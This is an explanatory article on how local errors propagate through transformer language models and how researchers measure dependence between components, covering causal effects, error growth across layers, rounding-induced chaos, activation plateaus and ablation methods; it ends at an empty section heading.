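# How local errors spread through a transformer, and how dependence between its components is measured

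## How the parts of a transformer depend on one another

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It predicts the next piece of a text by passing the text through a stack of layers, each with many small parts that compute in parallel. Later parts take the results of earlier parts as input, so an error in one part's output passes to later parts. Along the way, the error may grow or die out, or another change may offset it.

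Researchers cause such errors on purpose. In mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, they usually do this to find a circuit, which is a subset of the parts, with the connections between them, that together produce one behaviour. Breaking a part and watching what else changes is the most direct way to learn what depends on it. Hardware engineers cause errors to learn how much harm a faulty chip can do. Both groups first need to know which parts can affect which.

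### From tokens to logits

The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. It keeps one vector per token position, and every layer adds to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. At any depth, the stream is just the embedding plus the output of every component so far. A component is any part that adds its output to the stream, whether an attention head, an MLP or a whole layer.

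An attention head moves information between positions. At each position it multiplies the stream by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. To produce its output at position t, the head takes the dot product of the query at t with the key at t and at every earlier position s. A softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to one. The head averages the values with those weights, then multiplies the average by a fourth matrix, the output matrix. Up to a constant scaling of the scores:

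weight(t, s) = softmax over s of [ query(t) · key(s) ]

output(t) = output matrix × Σₛ weight(t, s) value(s)

Queries and keys thus settle where the head takes information from, while the values and the output matrix settle what it carries over.

An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is two matrix multiplications with a nonlinear function in between, and it works on each position separately. Heads and MLPs both take a normalised copy of the stream as input. GPT-2 uses layer norm, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned linear map. A common simplification, RMSNorm, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square.

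Write x for the stream that enters a layer, at all positions, and h₁ to hₙ for the layer's heads, and count the normalisation as part of each component. One layer then does this:

u = x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … + hₙ(x)

x′ = u + MLP(u)

Some transformers feed the MLP x instead of u, so the attention heads and the MLP run in parallel. After the last layer, the model normalises once more and multiplies by an unembedding matrix. This gives a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a final softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

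### What addition makes possible

Layer 9 of a transformer receives the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers, whereas in a network without a residual stream it would receive only the output of layer 8. Elhage and colleagues point out that information a component adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later component deletes it, which it can do by adding the negative.

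If one component's output changes by a vector δ, the residual stream at every later layer changes by δ plus any changes δ has caused in the components in between. Every later component therefore gets an altered input. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) analyzed GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. That makes 9,504 pairs of a head and another head in a later layer, not counting the MLPs, and within each pair the earlier head can affect the later one's queries, keys or values.

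Most of these possible dependencies are probably slight. A head works on a small subspace of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions out of hundreds or thousands, and if δ lies in directions that the head's input matrices map to zero, the head's output barely changes. Elhage and colleagues propose measuring this from the weights by multiplying the earlier component's output matrix by the later one's input matrix. The product, which they call virtual weights, describes the extent to which the later component reads the earlier one's output. Their calculation leaves out normalisation, which divides by the size of the whole vector, so a δ in any direction slightly rescales the input to every later component at that position. Strict independence is therefore rare, and it is more useful to ask how large a dependence is.

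Errors move much less freely between positions. The additions, the MLPs and the normalisation all act within a single position. Only attention carries information between positions, and only forward, since a head never uses positions that come later in the text. An error at the third token can reach the tenth only if some head at a later position uses a key or a value computed from the damaged stream. A damaged key changes how much weight the third token gets and, because the weights add up to one, how much all the others get. A damaged value changes what the head copies. A damaged query changes the head's output only at its own position, though attention in a later layer can carry that change to later positions. An error that arises at the third token after the last attention layer cannot affect the prediction at the tenth.

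### Local errors and the causal graph

A local error is a change to one place in the computation that leaves everything before it intact. Four kinds are common. An experimenter can remove a component's output by replacing it with zeros or an average (ablation), or swap it for the same component's output on another input (patching). She can also add noise, or corrupt a single number, for instance by flipping one of its bits.

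An error can also start in the token embeddings. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares two ways of introducing one there. The first adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the key words, with a standard deviation three times that of the token embeddings, which produces vectors unlike any the model saw in training. The second replaces the key words with similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum", so the model still receives an ordinary sentence.

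All of these fit one formal picture. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, treat the network as a causal graph. The input comes from outside, and every activation is a variable that some function computes from the variables feeding into it. An intervention, written do(Z = z′), replaces the function for Z with the constant z′, and the experimenter recomputes everything downstream. The kinds of error differ only in the choice of z′. (A flipped bit in a weight is a slightly different animal, since it changes the function itself, at every position and on every input.)

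Causal effects are easier to measure in a transformer than in most subjects of causal research. Researchers can't observe how a patient who took drug A would have responded to drug B, but they can run a language model on the same sentence under any intervention. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) make this point in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, which brought this kind of analysis to the heads and neurons of transformers. The model's causal graph is also known down to the last parameter, although the variables in it have no obvious meaning.

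### Total, direct and indirect effect

The terms "total effect", "direct effect" and "indirect effect" come from statistics. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) uses the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug's total effect includes the effect of this aspirin. Its direct effect is the effect it would have if each patient took only as much aspirin as they would without the drug. Its indirect effect is the effect of withholding the drug but giving each patient as much aspirin as they would have taken with it.

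McGrath and colleagues apply this to a component Z with normal value z and altered value z′. All the other components are M, with normal values m and values m′ after Z changes, and the output is Y.

- Total effect: Y with Z = z′ and everything later free to respond, minus normal Y.
- Direct effect: Y with Z = z′ and M held at m, minus normal Y.
- Indirect effect: Y with Z = z and M set to m′, minus normal Y.

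Suppose a made-up network has three components, A, B and C, which run in that order, and its output is the sum of what they write. On some input, A writes 2. B writes half of whatever A wrote. C writes 2 minus whatever A wrote, but never less than zero. A is then removed.

| Run | A | B | C | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | |
| A removed, B and C respond | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | −1 (total) |
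| A removed, B and C held | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 (direct) |
| A kept, B and C as if A were gone | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | +1 (indirect) |

Removing A and measuring only the change in the output makes A seem half as important as measuring A's own contribution does. B makes the loss worse, but C more than makes up for B. Self-repair is the name for what C does here, where a later component compensates for a removal so that the output changes less.

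A component's total effect is also often larger than its direct effect. For example, a component at an earlier token position has no direct effect on the final prediction, because at least one attention head has to carry its output to the final position, but its total effect may still be large.

Total effects also don't show which paths connect the components. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) contrast a case where A affects the output only through B with one where A affects the output directly, while B reads A's output and boosts or cancels the signal. Altering whole components one at a time doesn't distinguish these cases. Distinguishing them requires path patching, which intervenes on a single path so that A's altered output reaches only a chosen later component.

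In the table, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect because the output is a plain sum. A real transformer normalises before it computes logits, so the two effects need not add up to the total. Suppose the last step divides the sum by 1 while A's vector is in the stream and by 0.8 when it is removed. The total effect becomes 2/0.8 − 3 = −0.5, the direct effect becomes 1/0.8 − 3 = −1.75, and the indirect effect stays at +1. The direct and indirect effects now add up to −0.75 instead of −0.5.

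Pearl proves that direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear systems. He also gives a relation that holds in any system: the total effect of a change equals its indirect effect minus the direct effect of undoing it. In this example, the direct effect of undoing the change is found by putting A back while B and C stay at 0 and 2, which moves the output from 2.5 to 4, a difference of 1.5. The indirect effect is 1, so the total effect is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. In practice the discrepancy from simple addition may be small. Vig and colleagues found that direct and indirect effects came close to summing to the total for the strongest heads in GPT-2 small, though they noted that this was not guaranteed. McGrath and colleagues avoid the issue by freezing the normalisation factor at its value in the intact run when they measure direct effects.

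The original papers can be confusing because they use two names for the same experiment. Vig and colleagues start from a change to the input, such as "The nurse said that" to "The man said that", and treat the component as a mediator, like the aspirin. Their total effect is the effect of changing the word. A neuron's indirect effect is the effect of leaving the sentence alone and giving that neuron (a single entry in a layer's vector) the value it would have had with "man". *Causal Abstraction* (2023) also defines the three terms from the input, and *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) also uses "indirect effect" for the change that follows when one sets a component to another value. McGrath and colleagues start from the component instead, and in their terms that change is the component's total effect. Their terms suit questions about local errors better,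 because a local error starts in a component.

### A standard task and a standard measure

Many of the experiments use the same small task, called indirect object identification (IOI). A typical input is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and its correct next word is "Mary". The task can be solved by finding the names, dropping the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues built such sentences from 15 templates with random first names, and traced the behaviour in GPT-2 small to 26 attention heads. The task is good for studying dependence because it has a right answer and an obvious wrong one, and because solving it requires moving information between positions.

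The usual measure of success is the logit difference:

logit difference = logit(Mary) − logit(John)

The logit difference between the right name and the wrong one equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and a difference of 3.56 means the right name is about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of the sentences. The right name's probability still averaged only 49%, because many other words can follow "gave a drink to".

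Heimersheim and Nanda give the main reasons for using the logit difference. If a component raises the logits of both names equally, perhaps because it signals only that a name comes next, its effect cancels out. The logit difference is also, apart from the normalisation, a linear function of the residual stream, so each component adds its own amount to it, as in the table above. Probability isn't linear in this way, and adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

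When an experiment repairs a damaged run by restoring one component, researchers usually rescale the measure, so that 0 stands for the damaged run and 1 for the intact one:

(repaired − damaged) / (intact − damaged)

where each term is a logit difference. The measure has a weakness that matters for errors in particular. A damaged model may favour the wrong name strongly. Any further damage that pushes it towards plain guessing then lowers the wrong name's logit and passes for a repair. Looking at the two logits separately is a cheap check.

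### Why watching is not enough

Correlated activity between two components does not show that one depends on the other, so recording every component's activity over many sentences cannot replace interventions, though it would take far less work. For example, two heads in the same layer both read x and neither reads the other's output, so neither can affect the other at that layer during one pass. But if both respond to a repeated name, their activity will correlate almost perfectly because it has the same cause.

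The same objection applies to probing classifiers, a popular older method in which researchers train a small model to predict some property of the text from a network's activations. A probe may find grammatical number in a layer, for example, even if the rest of the network never uses that information. Mueller and colleagues warn that units often correlate with a concept without causally affecting how the network handles it, so probing can return many false positives.

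A lack of correlation does not prove independence either. If A in the earlier example writes values between 2 and 5 on ordinary sentences, C writes zero on all of them. No amount of recording on such sentences would reveal a link between the two, and C would appear useless. C's dependence on A shows up only when someone removes A, a condition that never occurs naturally.

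## Whether small errors grow or fade with depth: theory and measurements

The least disruptive way to test how a transformer's components depend on each other is to introduce a small error. An experimenter adds a small vector to the residual stream at one layer, runs the later layers on the result, and measures how far their activations move from their normal values. The same model can seem to amplify errors a thousandfold or to absorb them, depending on the error's size and direction and on the metric used.

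### The error recursion

Write xₖ for the stream that enters layer k, and Fₖ(xₖ) for everything the layer adds to it. Then xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + Fₖ(xₖ). In the damaged run the stream is xₖ + δₖ instead. Subtracting the intact run from the damaged one gives

δₖ₊₁ = δₖ + Fₖ(xₖ + δₖ) − Fₖ(xₖ)

If δₖ is small, Fₖ is close to linear over so short a distance, and the last two terms come to Jₖδₖ. Here Jₖ is the layer's Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives that give how fast each entry of the output changes with each entry of the input. So

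δₖ₊₁ ≈ δₖ + Jₖδₖ = (I + Jₖ)δₖ

where I is the identity matrix. The error after a layer is the error before it plus the layer's Jacobian applied to it, and the error after many layers is a product of such matrices applied to the original error.

Now suppose that Fₖ never stretches the difference between two inputs by more than a factor L (its Lipschitz constant). The length of the error then obeys

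‖δₖ₊₁‖ ≤ (1 + L) ‖δₖ‖

*BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) derives this recursion and bound for a method that finds the layer where a hardware fault has flipped a bit.

An error whose length is multiplied by 1.1 at each layer is 21 times as long after 32 layers, and one multiplied by 0.9 ends at 0.03 times its original length. With L = 1, the bound allows an error to grow by a factor of more than four billion over the same 32 layers. Because 1 + L is at least 1, the bound also can't show that an error shrinks, although an error can shrink when Jₖδₖ points against δₖ.

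The bound is loose because it assumes the worst input and the worst direction at every layer, and that the layer's response points in the same direction as the error. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular. If Jₖδₖ is a tenth as long as δₖ and perpendicular to it, the error grows by a factor of √1.01, or about 1.005, per layer. Over 32 layers, the error grows by 17%, compared with the 21-fold growth the bound allows.

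### Absolute and relative error

Every layer adds to the stream, so the stream usually gets longer with depth. If an error doubles in length while the stream becomes four times as long, the error has doubled in absolute terms and halved in relative terms. Jing, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity*, therefore use the relative error

Rₖ = ‖damaged xₖ − intact xₖ‖ / ‖intact xₖ‖

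Relative error is usually the better guide to what later components receive, because they all take a normalised copy of the stream. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, write out the Jacobian of RMSNorm, leaving aside its learned scaling:

J = (1/S)(I − xxᵀ/‖x‖²)

where S is the root mean square of the entries of x. The bracket removes the part of the error that points along x, and the factor 1/S rescales the rest. If the stream becomes twice as long, the same absolute error reaches the next head or MLP at half the size. Normalisation can lengthen an error in absolute terms when S is below 1, but it can't increase a small error relative to the vector that carries it.

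Normalisation removes the part of the error along x from a component's input but not from the stream, so that part remains in the stream at later layers. The last normalisation before the logits removes it if it still points along the stream.

### Two measures of sensitivity

The directional condition number is the factor by which a tiny error in one chosen direction grows on its way through the model. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, define it as

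κ(x, v) = ‖J(x)v‖ ≈ ‖f(x + εv) − f(x)‖ / ε for very small ε

Here f is the whole computation from the token embeddings to the last hidden state before the unembedding, J is its Jacobian, and v is a unit vector. If ‖Jv‖ is 50, a tiny error along v in the embeddings is fifty times as long when it reaches the last hidden state. The largest value of ‖Jv‖ over all unit vectors v is the Jacobian's largest singular value, σ_max.

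The finite-time Lyapunov exponent comes from chaos theory and gives an average growth rate per layer in the worst direction:

Λ = (1/K) log σ_max[(I + J_K) … (I + J₂)(I + J₁)]

Over K layers, the worst-case error is multiplied by e^(ΛK). Multiplying the error by 1.1 at every layer corresponds to Λ ≈ 0.095, and multiplying it by 0.9 corresponds to Λ ≈ −0.105. As Farid (2026) points out in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, only the finite-K version of Λ makes sense for a transformer, which has at most about a hundred layers. The textbook version lets K go to infinity.

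Farid measured these exponents in Pythia-70M, which has 6 layers, and Pythia-160M, which has 12. Both belong to a family of open models with published checkpoints from throughout training. For single layers, Farid subtracted the growth of the stream, so the exponent describes relative error. The alignment score in the last row is the log of the whole stack's largest stretch divided by the sum of the logs of the single layers' largest stretches. It equals 1 if the direction each layer stretches most comes out as the direction the next layer stretches most.

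| | 70M, untrained | 70M, trained | 160M, untrained | 160M, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative exponent of a single layer (mean) | 0.75 | 2.32 | 0.59 | 2.17 |
| Exponent of the whole stack, per layer | 0.87 | about 1.1 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Alignment of successive layers | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

Training made single layers much more sensitive. In Pythia-70M, the typical worst-case stretch rose from a factor of about 2 to about 10. The sensitivity of the whole stack changed little, because the directions that one layer stretches most overlapped less and less with those that the next layer stretches most.

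These figures also show that a layer-by-layer bound can far exceed the actual growth. In the trained Pythia-160M, an error in the most sensitive direction grows about a thousandfold over the 12 layers, while the bound obtained by multiplying together each layer's largest stretch is in the tens of trillions.

Farid tested two very small models on eight prompts of 16 tokens, so the pattern may not hold at scale. The exponent describes the direction in which errors grow fastest, and a random error has only a small component in that direction, so an exponent above zero doesn't mean that ordinary errors grow rapidly.

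### Which parts of a layer amplify errors

Jaca and colleagues computed separate Jacobians for attention, the MLP, normalisation and the residual connection in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. They got the same qualitative results in Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters.

The MLPs amplify small errors. Their worst-case stretch was greater than 1 at every layer, and their average squared stretch of a random direction was greater than 1 in all but the first few layers. Both increased towards the end of the network.

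An error can change attention's output in two ways. If it alters the values but not the attention weights, the head still takes an average, so the resulting error can't exceed the largest error at any position times the most the value and output matrices can stretch a vector. If it alters the queries or keys, it changes the weights, and the head mixes in information from other tokens. Only a head that put all its weight on one token would avoid this second effect, and the heads spread their weight more widely, with an entropy between 0.4 and 0.8 of the maximum. The most that attention could amplify an error, taken over all positions together, was a factor above 1 at every layer and grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens.

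Normalisation counteracts this growth by dividing by the size of the stream. The residual connection carries the old error forward unchanged, and the layer's response is added to it. The total error then depends on whether that response points in the same direction as the old error, at right angles to it or in the opposite direction, so the separate Jacobians don't determine whether errors grow. For example, if an MLP doubles an error and reverses its sign, adding the result to the old error gives a total of the same length as the original.

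Jaca and colleagues therefore also sent a small error of finite size through the whole model, starting from the embedding of one token. The error grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed roughly level through the middle and shrank in the last ones. In the middle layers, its size was almost exactly proportional to its initial size (a fitted power of 0.993, where 1 is exact proportion), as the recursion predicts. Below a certain initial size, the later error stopped shrinking however small the initial one was. This floor was at about 0.0005, which matches the spacing of the 16-bit numbers that the model computes with.

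### Rounding errors

A computer stores each number with a fixed count of binary digits and rounds the result of every operation. Rounding is thus a source of local errors in every component of every model, with no experimenter involved. Islam and colleagues studied what happens to such errors in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They shifted the token embeddings by a length ε along a chosen direction, computed mostly with 32-bit numbers, and compared the last hidden states. They describe three regimes:

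- **Constant:** the shift is so small that rounding removes it, and the output is the same to the last bit.
- **Chaotic:** the shift survives, and the rounding differences it sets off outweigh its own effect.
- **Signal-dominated:** the shift is large enough for its own effect to outweigh the rounding.

With ε = 0.1, shifts in the directions that the Jacobian stretches most grew the most. With ε = 10⁻¹⁰, the differences between directions largely disappeared. For each of the Jacobian's 4,096 singular directions, Islam and colleagues also looked for the largest shift that leaves the output identical. It averaged 9 × 10⁻¹¹ and varied little between directions, although the singular values ranged from 615 down to almost zero. At this scale, the spacing between floating-point numbers matters more than the function the model has learned.

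As the shift increases in tiny steps, most steps leave the output unchanged and a few make it jump. Islam and colleagues divided each change in the output by the length of the step. The median ratio was exactly zero in both models. For Llama, the mean was 3.8 million on a set of harmful requests and 8.8 million on a set of general-knowledge questions. For GPT-OSS, the means on the same sets were 676,000 and 263,000.

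The means are so large because any jump divided by a minute step gives an enormous ratio. "Chaos" here describes this local slope, and the jumps themselves are usually small. The greatest drift over a whole sweep was 0.015 for Llama on the knowledge questions and below 0.0004 in the other three cases. In those three, the gap between the two highest logits stayed the same to four decimal places.

Small jumps in a model's output can change its top token when two tokens are nearly tied. Islam and colleagues took the prompt "The capital of France is" and shifted its embeddings until the top two logits were almost equal. They then tried a grid of further shifts around that point, none larger than 10⁻⁸ along either axis. The top token differed in about 16% of neighbouring pairs of grid points, and the grid broke up into some 800 separate patches. Because they had to construct this near-tie, the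 experiment doesn't show how often a model comes this close to a tie on its own.

Once a rounding difference flips a token, the model continues from text with a different meaning. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, studied an artificial version of this feedback, in which a model repeatedly receives the average embedding of its own next-token prediction as input. Jones ran each loop twice, changing only how the runs were batched, which alters the rounding. In the smallest model, the text changed in 173 of 192 already chaotic loops, but in only 7 of 192 loops that had settled into repetition.

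Rounding can also distort sensitivity measurements. In one case, Islam and colleagues got a condition number above 900 from a single pair of runs, although it cannot exceed the Jacobian's largest singular value, which was 615. Averaging over a hundred runs with tiny random shifts lowered the estimate to about 600.

These results seem to conflict with *BitFlipScope*, where Karamat and colleagues assume that an error propagates smoothly after the layer in which it arises. Error size explains much of the conflict, because a fault that visibly damages the output is many orders of magnitude larger than 10⁻¹⁰ and belongs to the signal-dominated regime. The near-perfect proportionality that Jaca and colleagues found above the rounding floor also supports a smooth model for small errors that are still larger than rounding. But the bound doesn't prove smoothness, since with L = 1 it allows an error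 to double in one layer and stay the same size in the next. The Jacobian also describes large errors poorly, because the layers are not linear over such distances.

### Noise of graded size

To see where the linear description fails, researchers increase the size of an error step by step and plot the response. Under the Jacobian's linear approximation, the later change is proportional to the error. *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024) instead describes plateaus, where the output hardly changes until the error reaches a certain size. According to a summary in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani et al., 2024), the plateaus surround activations that the model itself produced, but not random points drawn from a similar distribution. So the later layers' tolerance for errors depends on the activation being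 near one that occurs in normal use.

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) gradually changed the residual stream just after the first layer from that of one prompt to that of another. The output stayed nearly the same for much of the way, then switched abruptly. They call the areas on either side of the switch stable regions. Models with random weights had no such regions, and the boundaries were sharper in larger models and after more training.

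Janiak and colleagues found that a path between two prompts typically crossed one boundary while hundreds or thousands of gates inside the MLPs changed sign, so the boundaries aren't just the points where gates switch on or off. Shinkle showed that the softmax in attention can produce plateaus by turning a gradual change in scores into a sudden change in weights, but reported that it wasn't responsible for the plateaus found in real models.

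A plateau is meaningful only relative to a sensible scale, such as the typical distance between activations. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) added errors of length 0 to 101 at layer 6 of GPT-2 small. Two real activations there are about 82 apart on average, so the longest errors exceeded that distance.

### Absorption in later layers

In June 2026 Jing and colleagues published a layer-by-layer version of the experiment, mainly on Llama-2-7B. They added random Gaussian noise to the output of one layer, scaled to a chosen fraction of the stream's length, and tracked the relative error Rₖ to the last layer. With 1% noise, errors from early layers grew, while errors from middle and late layers shrank. With 0.01% noise, errors grew from every layer they show.

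Jing and colleagues explain the contrast by nonlinearity. They argue that small errors follow the recursion and accumulate, whereas larger ones engage normalisation, the softmax and the activation functions, which push the stream back towards its usual states. They call this absorption and describe it as an active process.

The evidence for an active process is weaker than it looks. As the stream grows, an uncorrected error shrinks relative to it, and the angle between the damaged and intact streams shrinks too. This could explain some of the absorption at 1% noise. It could not explain the growth at 0.01%, but rounding might. The paper reports 16-bit arithmetic, in which neighbouring numbers differ by 0.05% to 0.1%, so the 0.01% noise is smaller than the rounding step. Jing and colleagues rule out a numerical artefact because the switch from growth to absorption is gradual, but the effect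 of rounding would also fade gradually as the noise increased. Repeating the sweep with 32-bit numbers, and reporting absolute errors as well, would help to separate these explanations.

Whatever causes absorption, measuring it can help compress a model. Jing and colleagues define a layer's absorption coefficient as the relative error at the last layer divided by the relative error where the noise entered, averaged over inputs. They used these coefficients to decide how many weights to delete from each layer. For Llama-2-7B with 70% of its weights deleted, one standard method gave a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 30.6. Correcting that method with the absorption coefficients lowered the perplexity to 23.2, while a random correction raised it to 36.7. In the 13-billion-parameter version, however, correcting with the coefficients made no real difference.

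### Sensitive directions

Plateaus are wider in some directions than in others, and there is a theoretical reason to expect this. Many researchers think that language models use superposition, which means storing more features than the stream has dimensions by giving the features directions that are only nearly perpendicular. Each active feature then causes slight false signals along the others. To compute reliably, a network would have to suppress these signals while still responding to the real features.

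Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this in six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. At an early layer, they rotated the stream's vector towards a chosen direction without changing its length, then measured the resulting change at the second-to-last layer. The angle at which this change passes a threshold marks the edge of the plateau. They derived candidate feature directions from matched sentences, for instance by averaging the difference between pairs such as "He ran home" and "She ran home".

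The test is whether a mixture of two such directions has to go further to leave the plateau than either direction alone. Let a and b be the components of an error along the two directions, each divided by the size at which that direction alone breaks the plateau. The edge then fits the curve

aᵖ + bᵖ = 1

If p = 2, mixtures break the plateau at the same rescaled size as the pure directions, so the pure directions aren't special. If p is larger, mixtures break it only at a larger rescaled size. In Google's Gemma-2-9B, the median p was 2.30 for feature directions, which came from matched sentences, and 2.02 for random directions. The most informative control also gave 2.02. It used differences between randomly paired texts, which have the same statistics as the feature directions but no shared concept. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually turned the feature directions into random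 ones, p declined steadily towards 2.

The difference is consistent but small. By the formula, an equal mixture needs an error 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large, or about 5% larger for p = 2.30. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true effect is probably larger, because their directions only approximate the features the model uses. In a toy network whose features they knew exactly, p was between 3 and 3.4, and it fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when the directions were moderately off. That network has only two layers and an unusual activation function, so the results support the method more than any particular value of p.

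They also give other possible explanations for a plateau. Training might produce a general robustness, or the later layers might return any unusual state to the region where normal states lie, without treating features as directions. In preliminary experiments, directions chosen only for a high p didn't otherwise behave like features.

### Why sensitivity does not identify a circuit

The length of an error is a poor predictor of its effect on a particular behaviour. The stream of GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, but the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" depends, apart from normalisation, on only one direction at the final position. A random error at that position has on average 1/768 of its squared length in that direction, or about 3.6% of its length. A small error along this direction can therefore reverse the answer when a much larger error in other directions might not.

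An error in the stream also reaches every later component at once. If the last layer moves by 2%, one head may have passed on the whole error, or fifty heads may each have passed on a little. If the error fades, the stream may have grown, the later components may not have responded to the error, or one of them may have written the error's negative. Only the last of these would be self-repair, and telling them apart requires measuring what each component writes.

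Computing the Jacobian for every pair of components would still miss some dependencies. In the made-up network from the introduction, C responds to A only when A is below 2. On an input where A writes 4, the derivative of C with respect to A is therefore zero, and adding noise smaller than 2 to A doesn't affect C either.

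## Removing one component and measuring the output

Some dependencies, like C's dependence on A in that network, appear only after a large change. Circuit researchers therefore usually remove a component's whole output and measure the total effect. But later layers still receive some vector in place of that output, even if it is all zeros, and the measured effect can depend heavily on which vector the experimenter picks.

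### What takes the component's place

A component's output on input x has two parts:

A(x) = μ + d(x)

Here μ is the component's average output over a set of reference inputs, and d(x) is the part specific to x. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, uses this split to compare zero and mean ablation.

Zero ablation deletes both parts. It shows how the model would perform if the component added nothing to the stream. Michel and colleagues introduced the method for attention heads in 2019, according to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026).

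Mean ablation replaces a component's output with μ, its average over a set of reference inputs. This removes only d(x), so it measures how much the component's response to the particular input matters. Anything the component writes on all the reference inputs remains, so the choice of those inputs affects the result. For example, a head's average output over IOI sentences may still signal that a name comes next, while its average over ordinary web text probably won't.

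Resample ablation replaces the component's output on x with its output on another input, drawn at random from the same set. This removes all information about x from the component's output but adds information about the other input. The result shows how much worse the model performs when this component's output comes from the wrong sentence. In a variant called counterfactual ablation, the experimenter picks another input that matches x in everything except the detail under study, such as the same sentence with different names, so the information the two sentences share is preserved.

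Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the same constant vector for every input, chosen to change the model's predictions as little as possible on average. It measures how well the model could do if the component's output carried no information about the current input. Li and Janson introduced it in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024).

The four methods can give four different effects for the same head. Suppose a head adds 4, 5 and 9 to the logit difference on three equally likely sentences, respectively, and no later component responds to it. The damage is the average size of the change in the logit difference.

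| Ablation | Value put in | Size of change on each sentence | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 4, 5, 9 | 6 |
| Resample | 4, 5 or 9 at random | 2, 1.67, 3 (averages) | 2.22 |
| Mean | 6 | 2, 1, 3 | 2 |
| Optimal | 5 | 1, 0, 4 | 1.67 |

Zero ablation does the most damage because it also deletes the 6 that the head adds on average. The optimal constant is the median, 5, which minimises the average absolute distance.

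If the experimenter averages the signed changes, zero ablation gives −6, optimal ablation gives −1, and mean and resample ablation both give exactly 0. Mean ablation would then make the head appear to do nothing, although it changed the logit difference on all three sentences.

### The case for optimal ablation

Li and Janson argue that replacing a component's output does harm in two ways. Deletion is the loss of the information the output carried about the input x. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement itself, which may cause later layers to process x as if it were a different input, or may be inconsistent with the rest of the stream in a way that never occurred in training. They hold that only deletion reflects the component's importance, so the best replacement is the one that does the least harm while carrying no information about x.

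They prove that no replacement drawn independently of x does less average damage than the best constant. Let g(a) be the average damage when the constant a replaces the component. If a method draws its replacements independently of x, its damage is the average of g over those replacements, which can't be lower than the lowest value of g. In the example, g(4) = 2, g(5) = 1.67 and g(9) = 3, and resample ablation's damage is the average of the three, 2.22.

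For a real model, Li and Janson search for the constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean. They tested the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small on the IOI task. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. They conclude that spoofing accounts for most of the damage the older methods measure. Optimal ablation also gave the ranking of components closest to that from counterfactual ablation, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

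The conclusion about spoofing depends partly on defining spoofing as all damage that a better constant would avoid. But a constant can also reproduce part of a component's useful contribution. If a head raises the logits of all names on every IOI sentence, the optimal constant can do the same, and the head then scores as unimportant even if the model would fail without that boost. This scoring suits a search for heads that distinguish Mary from John, but it would miss heads like this one that the model needs. The method also doesn't require the constant to resemble anything the component normally outputs.

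Optimal ablation did less well in a later test. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) used *MIB*, their benchmark for interpretability methods, to compare circuits found with different kinds of ablation. They scored each method by how far its circuits' behaviour was from the full model's, averaged over many circuit sizes, so lower scores are better. For IOI in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation scored 0.30, mean ablation 0.29 and counterfactual ablation 0.03, while random circuits scored 0.75.

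The comparison is biased towards counterfactual ablation, because the benchmark also uses counterfactual ablation to evaluate the finished circuits. Li and Janson had proposed learning the constants jointly with the circuit, but Mueller, Geiger and colleagues learned them separately to save computation. The result is therefore evidence against using this lower-compute version of optimal ablation to find circuits. It doesn't test the method's original use, measuring the importance of one component.

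### When the choice matters

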